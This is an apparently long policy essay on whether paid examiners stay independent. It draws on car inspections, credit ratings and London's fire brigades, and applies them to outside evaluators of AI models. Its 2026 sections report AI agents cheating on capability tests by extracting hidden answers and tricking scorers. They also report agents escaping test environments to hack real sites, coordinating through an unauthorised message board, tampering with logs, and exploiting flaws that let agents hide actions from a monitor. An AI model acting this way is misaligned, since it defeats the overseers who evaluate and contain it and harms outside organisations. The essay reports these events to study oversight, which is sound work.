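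Hubbard (1998), in *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, studied individual inspections in California and found that drivers could generally give garages an incentive to pass them. State officials failed vehicles more than twice as often as private garages did, after allowing for differences between the vehicles. An earlier version of the study, *Consumer Beliefs and Buyer and Seller Behavior in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, comes close to directly measuring how much business a garage loses by failing vehicles. Drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed them than to one that had failed them. An independent garage that failed one more vehicle a month lost 5.6 inspections a month in the long run, far more than the business of the driver whose vehicle failed. Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, found that demand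 depended on a garage's failure rate across all its customers, so drivers apparently hear which garages are strict.

If garages are lenient because they fear losing customers, those with more rivals nearby should be more lenient. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, using 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages in New York State, where the government fixes the price, so garages cannot compete on it. The average pass rate was 93%, and each additional rival within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of just under 0.1 percentage points. This effect is tiny, equivalent to passing roughly one in every hundred cars that would otherwise fail.

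The New York data come from ordinary business, so stations in areas with many competitors might differ in other ways. Two comparisons make competition the more likely explanation. At 442 stations that tested only their owners' fleets, such as police cars, pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby. The effect also appeared only in cars built before 2001, which the rules made easier to pass after a mechanic had wiped their stored fault codes.

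Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, think the American studies found only a small effect of competition because most of those garages already had plenty of rivals, so the main effect had already occurred. In Chile the government decides by tender how many firms may inspect cars in each area, and about half of the areas have only one. They followed more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old. When a new firm entered, the chance that a vehicle passed at an existing station rose by nearly 10 percentage points. On the emissions test alone, the pass rate rose from 90% to about 95%, so stations rejected about half as many cars. The increase was largest where a monopoly had ended, and it began at least two quarters before the new firm opened, when the existing firm already knew that a rival was coming.

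They also report that air pollution rose by about 20% in areas that gained a competitor. This figure needs confirmation, because it is surprisingly large and a Californian study that they cite found that repairs after failed tests had no measurable effect on air quality. The change in pass rates is better supported, because it comes from comparing the same vehicles and stations before and after a competitor entered.

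In Chile, a private car inspection firm with a monopoly charges the drivers whose cars it tests, yet it fails more cars than competing firms do. Because those drivers can't go to another firm, r in the inequality is close to zero even though the tested party pays. This suggests reformers should worry more about who chooses the examiner than about who pays.

Barahona and colleagues therefore recommend one inspection firm per area, chosen by competitive tender. They prefer this to heavier penalties because they doubt that the government could credibly threaten anything worse than taking away a firm's concession. If a monopoly is politically impossible, they would let several firms operate, assign each driver to one, and charge drivers who switch.

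For AI, assigning developers to different evaluators looks better than giving one evaluator a monopoly. Car inspectors follow a standard procedure, but AI evaluators are still working out how to test, and if there were only one, no other evaluator could catch what it missed. Chile's car inspection monopoly also has thousands of customers, so no single driver has much power over it. An AI evaluator with five developers as clients has much more to fear from each of them, and a developer can lobby for a different evaluator in a way that a car owner cannot.

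Competition need not always lead to misconduct. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) shows in a theoretical model that markets with many small firms can resist it if firms respond to new rivals by specialising. An evaluator known for testing biological risk, for example, may face little competition from one that tests models' hacking ability, at least until both offer the same certificate.

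### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Under the issuer-pays model, the borrower or the bank selling a security hires the agency, and investors read the rating for free. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate securities backed by mortgages. A bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could try another, as Kalkar and colleagues recount, and many securities backed by risky mortgages carried top ratings until the housing market collapsed.

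Duflo and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that bad forecasting was not the only reason the agencies' ratings were wrong. Griffin and Tang found that, at one agency, the staff who monitored existing ratings judged complex securities more accurately than the staff who dealt with the business side. The difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades, so the agency had better information than its ratings reflected. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and an agency paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

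More competition among credit rating agencies didn't help either. Bennett and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn, who found that ratings rose when a third agency entered the market.

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge for their ratings up front. This reduces the money that a bank can withhold from an agency that gives it bad news, but the bank can still take its next security to another agency.

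In May 2010, during the debate on the Dodd-Frank financial reform bill, the US Senate adopted an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have stopped issuers from choosing which credit rating agency gave each new structured security its first rating. A board under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, would have made the choice, but issuers would still have paid. The final Act instead required the SEC to study the scheme and adopt it unless an alternative looked better. The SEC's staff reported in 2012, but the SEC never introduced the scheme.

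Opponents had argued that an agency with guaranteed work would have less reason to be accurate, and that investors would mistake the board's choice for a government endorsement. The first objection is serious if the board ignores accuracy. Gujarat dealt with it by paying accurate auditors more, but a re-check there could expose a bad reading within weeks. A bad rating may not become obvious until the borrower defaults years later, so it is much harder to reward good raters promptly. AI evaluation falls between the two. A second team can repeat a hacking test in weeks, but nobody can quickly check a judgment that a developer's safety practices will hold up over the next few years.

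### What reputation can do

Defenders of private examiners reply that a report is worth buying only if people believe it. An examiner caught lying loses all its clients at once, which makes P large. Where only a few examiners share the market, each has more to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept part of this argument and present some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat.

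But a large P does little to deter dishonesty when q is tiny. With a 1% chance of exposure, the evaluator in the earlier example would need to stand to lose more than $90 million for honesty to pay. Severe AI accidents may be rare, so a careless evaluator could work for years without anyone finding out.

Reputation also depends on whose opinion counts. Californian drivers rewarded garages with a reputation for leniency. Before the reform, a Gujarati plant needed a report to satisfy the law, and it hardly mattered that nobody believed it. A legal duty to buy an audit can weaken reputation in this way, because it creates customers who want the document but don't care about the information in it. A developer that voluntarily commissions an evaluation to reassure a sceptical bank at least needs the bank to trust the evaluator. Reputation should work best when the reader of the report can refuse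 to deal with the company, can tell good examiners from bad ones, and learns of mistakes reasonably soon. Before 2008, large investors came close to meeting the first two conditions, and the rating agencies were few and well known, but that was not enough for reputation to work.

### Dependence on ministers and budgets

A government laboratory doesn't need developers' fees, but it still depends on the government for next year's budget. The same inequality applies, with V as the laboratory's funding and r as the extra chance of a cut after an unwelcome finding. A finding might be unwelcome because a minister is seeking investment from the developer, or because the government has already bought the model under test. The US government's AI testing centre, for example, belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American business.

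Public inspectors have a mixed record. California's state officials were much stricter than its private garages, but Gujarat's High Court brought in private auditors because government inspections seemed to have failed. Officials have no customers to lose, but they can still take bribes, avoid trouble or lack the staff to do the job.

Legislators can protect a public evaluator's income much as they can a private one's. The PCAOB, which oversees American auditors, gets its funding from a compulsory fee on public companies. Kalkar and colleagues suggest shielding whichever body licenses AI evaluators from political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary caps. A public laboratory that does the testing itself needs the same protection at least as much.

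An endowment protects an examiner's independence for a while. Over six years, Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, an outside body that hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Trustees must consent before anyone ends a board member's contract. But Meta decides whether to add to the trust, so the board still has a reason to please the company as the money runs down.

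An evaluator may stay independent for longer if both government and industry fund it. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is funded jointly by the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, and committees independent of both review its research. Either funder can still withdraw its money, but a regulator and the industry it regulates will seldom favor the same incorrect finding.

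## Private evaluation of AI models as it works now

METR does not charge developers for its evaluations, so a displeased developer has no fee to withhold but can refuse to let METR test its next model. Most private evaluators depend on developers for access in this way, regardless of who pays them, and several spent the autumn of 2026 negotiating what they could see and publish.

### Who pays the evaluators

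METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is funded by donations. It refuses money given or directed by employees of frontier developers. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes that it has never taken payment from a frontier developer for running an evaluation. METR does accept free model access and tokens from developers, which it uses for both evaluations and its own research. This support saves METR money, but a developer could withdraw it at any time.

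Staff are a large expense. Barnes explains that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model, so METR needs people who could otherwise work for the developers and has to compete with them on pay.

Most of the other specialist groups, which include Apollo Research and Transluce, are also non-profits, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, complains in the same article that the field still lacks a viable business model. Commercial firms such as Irregular have a more familiar one, in which a client, often the developer of the AI model being tested, pays for a test.

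Consultancies, accountants and insurers are now entering the market. The consultancy Accenture evaluates Anthropic's models through Faculty, its AI business. AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, has joined with AIUC, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, to sell a combined service (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). An accountant carries out a SOC 2 examination, a standard review of how a company protects its customers' data, and AIUC's certification adds quarterly technical tests of the company's AI agents. An insurer that covers an AI product has a financial reason to test carefully, because it pays for accidents that a lax test misses. But it pays only up to the policy's limit, so this reason is weakest for the largest disasters.

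Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments, so she has an interest in the growth of this market. But she concedes that accountants' experience with controls and records does not qualify them to judge every part of an AI system, and that technical evaluators need more than knowledge of how models behave to judge a company's governance. The defence contractor Booz Allen also evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Axios that many evaluations measure only performance and leave out, for example, how often a model introduces vulnerabilities into the software it writes.

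### What outside evaluators found in 2026

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI gave METR the finished model and its raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for a task that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

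The time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR trusted neither number. It still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but it relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied.

METR published these results under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the text. Both sides understood informally that the review was only meant to check for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

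METR has published unfavourable findings although it depends on developers for access. In February Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim, which could still be true. Anthropic planned to revise its report, so in May METR (2026) published its original review alongside one that anticipated the revisions, which let readers see what the criticism had changed.

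From 21 July to 11 August, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI to attack the system that monitors its AI agents. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it relies on in practice, but they had not checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The researchers could not disclose where it had done so. The confidential test was useful, but outsiders had little way to judge how serious the flaws were.

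### The Hugging Face investigation

During that pilot, OpenAI was also dealing with a much more public failure. In July its agents had broken out of an internal cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher under contract to METR went to OpenAI to examine what the agents had done. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes them as saying they took no payment from OpenAI.

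METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate the attack. About 1,200 agents used the board, although each was supposed to be working in its own sealed environment. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary in the same report, the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheat, and also tried to tamper with logs.

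The investigation was planned for two days but took six, over three visits, because the researchers noticed gaps in the data. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express. If they had kept to the original schedule, they would have written their report from incomplete records.

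OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also edited its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. They also admitted that their choices in drafting, editing and redacting were influenced by the worry that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident.

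METR had admitted to similar pressure before. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which used information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR explained that its work relies on good relations with companies. It had therefore offered them a "silent exit" from the exercise, had been slow to object to redactions, and had sometimes held back unflattering claims. An evaluator that takes no fee can still soften its report so that companies will invite it back. METR deserves some credit for disclosing this, since readers could not have detected it.

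The August investigation established much more about what the agents did than about why they did it. METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, these would include searching the training data for earlier incidents of the same kind, and might include retraining models with parts of the data removed to see whether the behaviour disappeared. Both are far more intrusive than reading transcripts, and only the developer can grant the access they require.

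### Tests that reached real companies

Evaluators caused some incidents themselves. In August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that Irregular had run a hacking exercise in which it told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In one test the made-up target had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real one. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, paused the evaluations and notified the people affected. It had found no damage beyond the site's own data, though its review was still going on.

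Irregular had used the same testing environment for other developers' models and reported related incidents to them too. A developer that hires a specialist benefits from the specialist's experience with competitors' models, but one mistake by a shared supplier can spoil several developers' tests.

Other test environments also failed to contain models. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test and then got into outside organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). METR is investigating these cases. Meta also disclosed a testing incident.

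These incidents are weak evidence that a government laboratory would have been safer. UK AISI had a similar failure in July, when it deliberately gave models internet access during a cyber test without telling them how they could use it. It counted 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two of them involving an OpenAI model. Its staff found the problem through their own monitoring three days after the test began and contained it within about an hour.

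The victims in such cases have no contract with the evaluator and no say in how it runs its tests. More capable models make this problem worse, because an evaluator has to turn off a model's safeguards to measure what it can do and then rely on its own containment. After the incidents, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on internet access, monitoring and conditions for stopping a test. Irregular, whose mistake caused one of the incidents, is now helping to set the standard for preventing them by writing a guide to safe practice.

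### Evaluators inside the developers

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same. Embedded evaluators can watch training and talk to staff, so they might discover things that no test of a finished model would reveal.

The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, whose Faculty business leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one evaluation contract, so it should be harder to intimidate than a small firm. But it could also lose the joint business,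 which may be worth much more than the evaluation fee. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act guards against this kind of pressure in financial auditing.

On 15 October Anthropic announced a different arrangement with METR. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions within narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the six work separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

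Other evaluators get less access than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic is creating an intermediate level, at which evaluators will see more and publish without approval, and says it may move SecureBio to that level after the review. This is a reasonable way to build trust with a newcomer, but it means an evaluator that wants more access has to make a good impression on the company it is examining.

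Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares METR's presence at the company to the supervision of large banks, where regulators station examiners permanently to spot risks early. Anthropic concedes that the analogy is imperfect. One large difference is that a bank cannot send its examiners away, because they work for a public authority with legal powers, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

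OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It offered them some of the resources that its own researchers use, including unreleased models, source code and training data, but each evaluator has a narrow task and a limited time:

- Apollo has a team of six for four months to examine whether models could work covertly against their developers. It can use what employees tell it only if it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it.
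- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It had proposed a broader survey.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

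In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. The terms limit which staff the evaluators can talk to and give them no access to the company's internal chat. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made similar criticisms. OpenAI said it dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, employees who saw this may be less willing to talk freely to evaluators, and the access agreements depend on their openness.

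The main arrangements differ as follows.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Access | Developer's control over publication | If the developer ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Donors | Near that of an employee | No veto; redactions in set categories | METR keeps its income but loses access |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI supplies tools and computing | Selected models, data and staff for four months | Redaction of confidential material | Apollo loses its access and the computing |
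| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Not settled when announced | Anthropic reserves approval over new evaluators' reports | Faculty loses the fee and access |
| Irregular's commercial tests | Usually the developer | Models, sometimes with safeguards lowered | Depends on the contract | Irregular loses a client |
| Accountants' examinations | The company under examination | Controls and records within an agreed scope | The report normally goes to the client | The accountant loses the fee |

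In every row of the table, the developer can end the evaluator's access without approval from a public authority. METR would be in the best position if this happened, because its income would continue and it could still write about anything it had learned from public information.

### The fight over publication

Before Anthropic announced its terms with METR, it and OpenAI reportedly sought much more control. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators published, although Amodei had promised in September that there would be none. Anthropic's position had apparently softened by 8 October. Anthropic said the account did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of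 reports.

Both companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. The companies discussed having employees watch the embedded teams and barring an evaluator from working inside two developers at once. The fear is reasonable, since evaluators do work for several developers and some of the information is very valuable. The trouble is that the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk.

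METR ran into this problem in its 5 November study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The work had begun well before the embedding agreement and was separate from it. Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks, and METR also interviewed staff. METR estimated that the models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI itself explained much of the acceleration. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic's redactions limited METR's ability to give more detailed estimates.

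Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote "We redacted a lot" in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would show competitors how to go faster, increasing the danger that METR was worried about. His argument may well be right, but it also suits a company that was preparing to sell its shares to the public, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material would have helped a competitor.

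Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the evaluator send its full report to a public oversight body as well as to the developer, and publish a shorter statement of the result and its limits. The oversight body would then see the evidence behind a redacted conclusion without any secrets being published. A neutral arbitrator would settle disputes about access.

More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in September demanding that evaluators have independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. They also said embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, a condition Accenture would have trouble meeting.

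### Whether evaluators are too close to developers

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to the leading developers. Critics have singled out people at METR for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long taken an interest in AI catastrophe. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR responded that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Staff also move between developers and evaluators, as when an Anthropic employee left for METR.

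Developers and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well qualified to evaluate its models. This is a good answer to the suggestion that the overlap proves bad faith. Few people can tell whether a model is faking good behaviour, and most of them learned how at a developer or alongside a developer's staff. METR has also criticised Anthropic's risk report, which counts against the idea that METR's staff go easy on friends.

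The reply is weaker against another version of the complaint, which concerns what evaluators choose to study. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning about an ideological "monoculture" among evaluators, and argue that the field concentrates on catastrophic risks from frontier models at the expense of more common harms in workplaces and public services. OpenAI's four pilots fit this description, since all deal with alignment and safeguards in models the company is training or using internally. Kalkar and colleagues have an interest here too, because some of them work for organisations that assess AI in everyday use. But even if METR is completely honest about every risk it studies, there may be other risks that nobody has studied.

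Accountants and consultants would have different backgrounds from other evaluators, but also more commercial ties, as Accenture has, and less experience with dangerous models. A developer or government that hires them alongside other evaluators would at least avoid relying on people who all share the same weakness.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to set up internal controls that monitor what their models can do and how they behave, and to have both an internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator check that the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board would receive the reports and make sure the problems were fixed.

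Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. It also leaves out most of what determines whether an audit is any good:

- who qualifies as an auditor, and what makes one independent
- who chooses the auditor
- what methods the auditor uses and how much it can see
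- whether anyone outside the company reads the report
- what the board must do if the auditor finds a serious problem

A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring a friendly firm to examine a small part of its controls and then filing the report away. A company that gave METR unrestricted access to its offices would also comply. The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time, and Illinois has already required annual audits starting in 2028.

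Administration officials met the companies on 3 December and set deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

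So the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards they would presumably audit against. An auditor could use that month to learn how the company works, but one that reported before the end of January would have to choose its own standards or accept the company's. The December statement left open the questions about qualifications, independence and publication.

By 4 December no signatory appeared to have announced a new auditor in response to the deadline. OpenAI says its November agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire already carry out its commitments under the accord. The accord doesn't define an auditor, so this claim is hard to dispute, even though Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and Transluce's first assignment lasts six weeks.

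## Services that governments took over

Under the White House accord, AI companies choose the private auditors who examine them. Firefighting in London, passenger screening at American airports and American grain inspection were also largely private at first. In each case a government later replaced private staff with public employees, though Congress did so for only part of the grain inspection service. In London, the private providers asked the government to take over.

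### London's fire brigades

After the Great Fire of 1666, the authorities in London tightened the building rules and ordered parishes to keep firefighting equipment, but insurance companies formed the first fire brigades, according to *The Economics of Fire Protection* (Carlson, 2005), a paper for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank. An insurer that had promised to rebuild a customer's house saved money if somebody put the fire out early. From about 1680, the companies therefore hired Thames boatmen and paid them for each fire they attended. Insurers also encouraged prevention by charging 2% of rental value to insure a brick house and 5% to insure a wooden one.

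Ten companies merged their fire brigades on 1 January 1833 to save money. The new London Fire Engine Establishment had 80 men and 19 stations. Its superintendent, James Braidwood, had run Edinburgh's brigade, and he trained his men to fight fires from inside buildings. The brigade had no official status, though many Londoners assumed that its engines belonged to the government.

When the Houses of Parliament burned down in 1834, the insurers reminded the government that nobody had insured the buildings. They said that if an insured property had caught fire elsewhere at the same time, their fire engines might have had to leave, and Westminster Hall would have burned too. According to Carlson, the acting Prime Minister replied that government interference would do little good and would probably "relax those private and parochial exertions" that had worked so well. This is a reasonable worry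 about any service that volunteers or private companies already provide. London continued to rely on the insurers for another thirty years.

### Whether insurers let uninsured houses burn

Tour guides and fire-service websites have often repeated a story about insurers' fire brigades. In the story, a brigade arriving at a burning house would look for its company's metal plaque, called a fire mark, and leave if it found a rival's mark or none.

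*Did Insurance Fire Brigades let uninsured buildings burn?* (Sillitoe, 2022) reviews the published evidence and finds that the companies' policy was generally to fight fires in uninsured buildings too. Daniel Defoe wrote in the 1690s that their firemen helped "whether in houses insured or not insured". In 1752 the London Assurance ordered its brigade to turn out to all alarms. Fire marks were a poor guide to whether a building was insured, because some stayed up long after the policy had lapsed and some buildings had more than one. The Albion company stopped using them in 1809, explaining that its firemen helped everyone who needed it.

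The insurance companies had a selfish reason for fighting fires in uninsured houses. John Drummond, who chaired the committee that managed their joint fire brigade, told a parliamentary inquiry in 1862 that a fire in an uninsured house might spread to an insured one next door. The companies also wanted the good publicity.

Individual firemen may have behaved worse than their orders required. From 1707–8 the law gave 30 shillings to the first engine at a fire, 20 to the second and 10 to the third, so crews raced each other and quarrelled over the money. Carlson thinks the story is probably fiction, but she also quotes an insurance company's history in which brigades mostly saved property that their own companies had insured. A magazine complained in 1840 that firemen in earlier times had too often refused to make an effort for other companies' customers. Sillitoe can easily imagine a crew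 going home if it had no reward to win, no water and no insured property to protect. He did not search the companies' archives, and he calls his conclusions tentative.

Outside London, some fire insurance companies refused to fight fires at uninsured properties. The County Fire Office's 1833 rules for provincial towns forbade its brigades to send engines to these properties unless somebody had promised to pay the expenses.

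The story also draws attention away from the placement of fire stations, a problem with much better evidence. An insurer could order its crews to fight every fire they reached and still put its stations where the crews would reach mostly insured property.

### Tooley Street and the insurers' notice to quit

In June 1861 fire spread through warehouses of hemp, saltpetre, tallow and other flammable goods in Tooley Street, on the south bank of the Thames. A wall collapsed on Braidwood and killed him. Firefighters took two weeks to bring the fire under control. Ewen's history for the Fire Brigades Union, *What Kind of Fire Service?* (2018), puts the losses at about £2 million.

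The MP Thomson Hankey told the Commons a month later that insurers had lost an estimated £1 million in the fire, while their premiums for all fire risks in London came to only £350,000 a year, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. The insurers raised their prices and, according to London Fire Brigade's *The Tooley Street fire*, insisted that warehouses store goods more safely. Merchants protested loudly about the increases, which some reports put as high as 300%.

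The brigade's annual cost also rose as London grew, from about £8,000 in 1833 to about £25,000 by the early 1860s. Ewen attributes the wish of insurers across Britain to give up firefighting to higher wages and the cost of new equipment, especially steam fire engines.

Customers paid for the brigade through their premiums, but only about £300 million of London's estimated £900 million of property was insured. The owners of the other two-thirds got firefighting for free. One or two insurers also free-rode by contributing nothing to the joint brigade. Insurers could not easily raise premiums to pay for more stations because, as Drummond told the inquiry, competition between them was too strong.

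Hankey also pointed out that insurers based their premiums on the risk of fire, so if the number of fires doubled, premiums would double too. Insurers lost money when a year's fires were worse than they had expected, but they could charge for a risk that stayed high. So they had less reason to put out fires than it might seem.

The parliamentary committee of 1862 praised the brigade's work but found that it had far too few men, engines and stations to protect all of London. The brigade's managers agreed, but they considered it good enough for the districts with the most insured property and did not want to pay for stations elsewhere. That year the companies notified the Home Secretary that they intended to give up the brigade.

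The government had little choice but to take over London's fire brigade. In 1865, the Home Office minister T. G. Baring argued that the city could not depend on a brigade that its owners might dissolve at any moment (Hansard, *Bill 153 Second Reading*). The fire insurers who owned the brigade were losing money on it and wanted to hand it over, unlike the owners of the private lighthouses.

### Who paid for the public brigade

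The UK Parliament's *Metropolitan Fire Brigade Act 1865* made the Metropolitan Board of Works, the public body that had built London's new sewers, responsible for fighting fires from 1 January 1866. Insurers gave the Board their fire stations and engines without compensation, and the Board took on the pensions the insurers had already granted. The Act also let the brigade's officers break into buildings, pull them down to stop a fire, and cut off the water in one district to increase the pressure in another.

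The money came from three sources. Parishes paid a local property tax of up to a halfpenny per pound of a property's annual value, the Treasury paid up to £10,000 a year, and insurers paid £35 a year for every £1 million of London property they insured. For a house insured for £1,000, the insurer paid about eight old pence a year.

Several MPs thought the insurers' contribution was too low. At £35 per million, they would pay a little over £10,000 a year, about £15,000 less than the old brigade cost them. Harvey Lewis proposed £87 10s. per million, which would have kept their payments at roughly the old level. According to Hansard, Sir Minto Farquhar replied that the insurers had no obligation to provide a brigade and might withdraw. Baring did not want to disturb a compromise that had taken three years to negotiate. Lewis lost by 61 votes to 16, and the insurers kept the good terms that their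 freedom to withdraw had helped them get.

The levy also did not vary with risk. Insurers paid the same eight pence on a warehouse full of tallow as on a brick house, if each was insured for £1,000. Acton Ayrton, another MP, wanted to charge a percentage of the premium, so that dangerous property would contribute more. Baring refused. He wanted some levy on insurers because the property tax fell on buildings and missed the valuable goods inside them, but he admitted that in principle it would be fairest if everyone were insured.

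MPs also considered charging people who had fires, as Manchester did. Baring objected that householders would then hide a fire and try to put it out themselves. The same objection applies to billing an AI developer for an investigation whenever it reports an accident, because the bill would discourage reporting.

The levy long outlasted the Board. Papers Past's *Fire Insurance in London* reports that in 1909 insurers owed nearly £37,000 on about £1,055 million of London property. A 1938 law relieved insurers of paying for fire brigades elsewhere in the country, but in London they still owed £35 per £1 million of property.

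### Whether the service improved

After ten years, the Board's chairman, Sir James Hogg, defended its record in the Commons with these figures from Hansard:

| | 1866 | 1875 or 1876 |
|---|---|---|
| Officers and men | 130 | 396 |
| Engine stations | 17 | 49 |
| River stations | 2 | 4 |
| Steam engines on land | 9 | 26 |
| All fires in the year | 1,338 | 1,529 |
| Serious fires in the year | 326 | 163 |

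The number of serious fires halved although the total number of fires rose. These figures come from the brigade's own reports, and the starting year, 1866, was already its first under the Board. They show improvement under public management, but not whether the insurers' brigade would have done worse in the same years.

The MP Charles Ritchie calculated that only 164 men were available on a typical night to cover 120 square miles, whereas the insurers and the parishes together had once had 175. The old brigade had been responsible for only about ten square miles. He complained that 637 men had left voluntarily, that some worked for days with hardly any rest, and that the Board had never set up its promised pension scheme; one fireman who lost a leg on duty got £10.

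Much of this was due to a lack of money. Before the transfer, the brigade's chief, Captain Eyre Massey Shaw, had estimated that London needed 575 officers and men at £70,000 a year. The Home Office told him that the plan would probably fail unless he cut the cost to about £50,000, so he proposed 350. By 1872 he was asking for 931, but the Board could not pay for them because of the halfpenny limit on the property tax.

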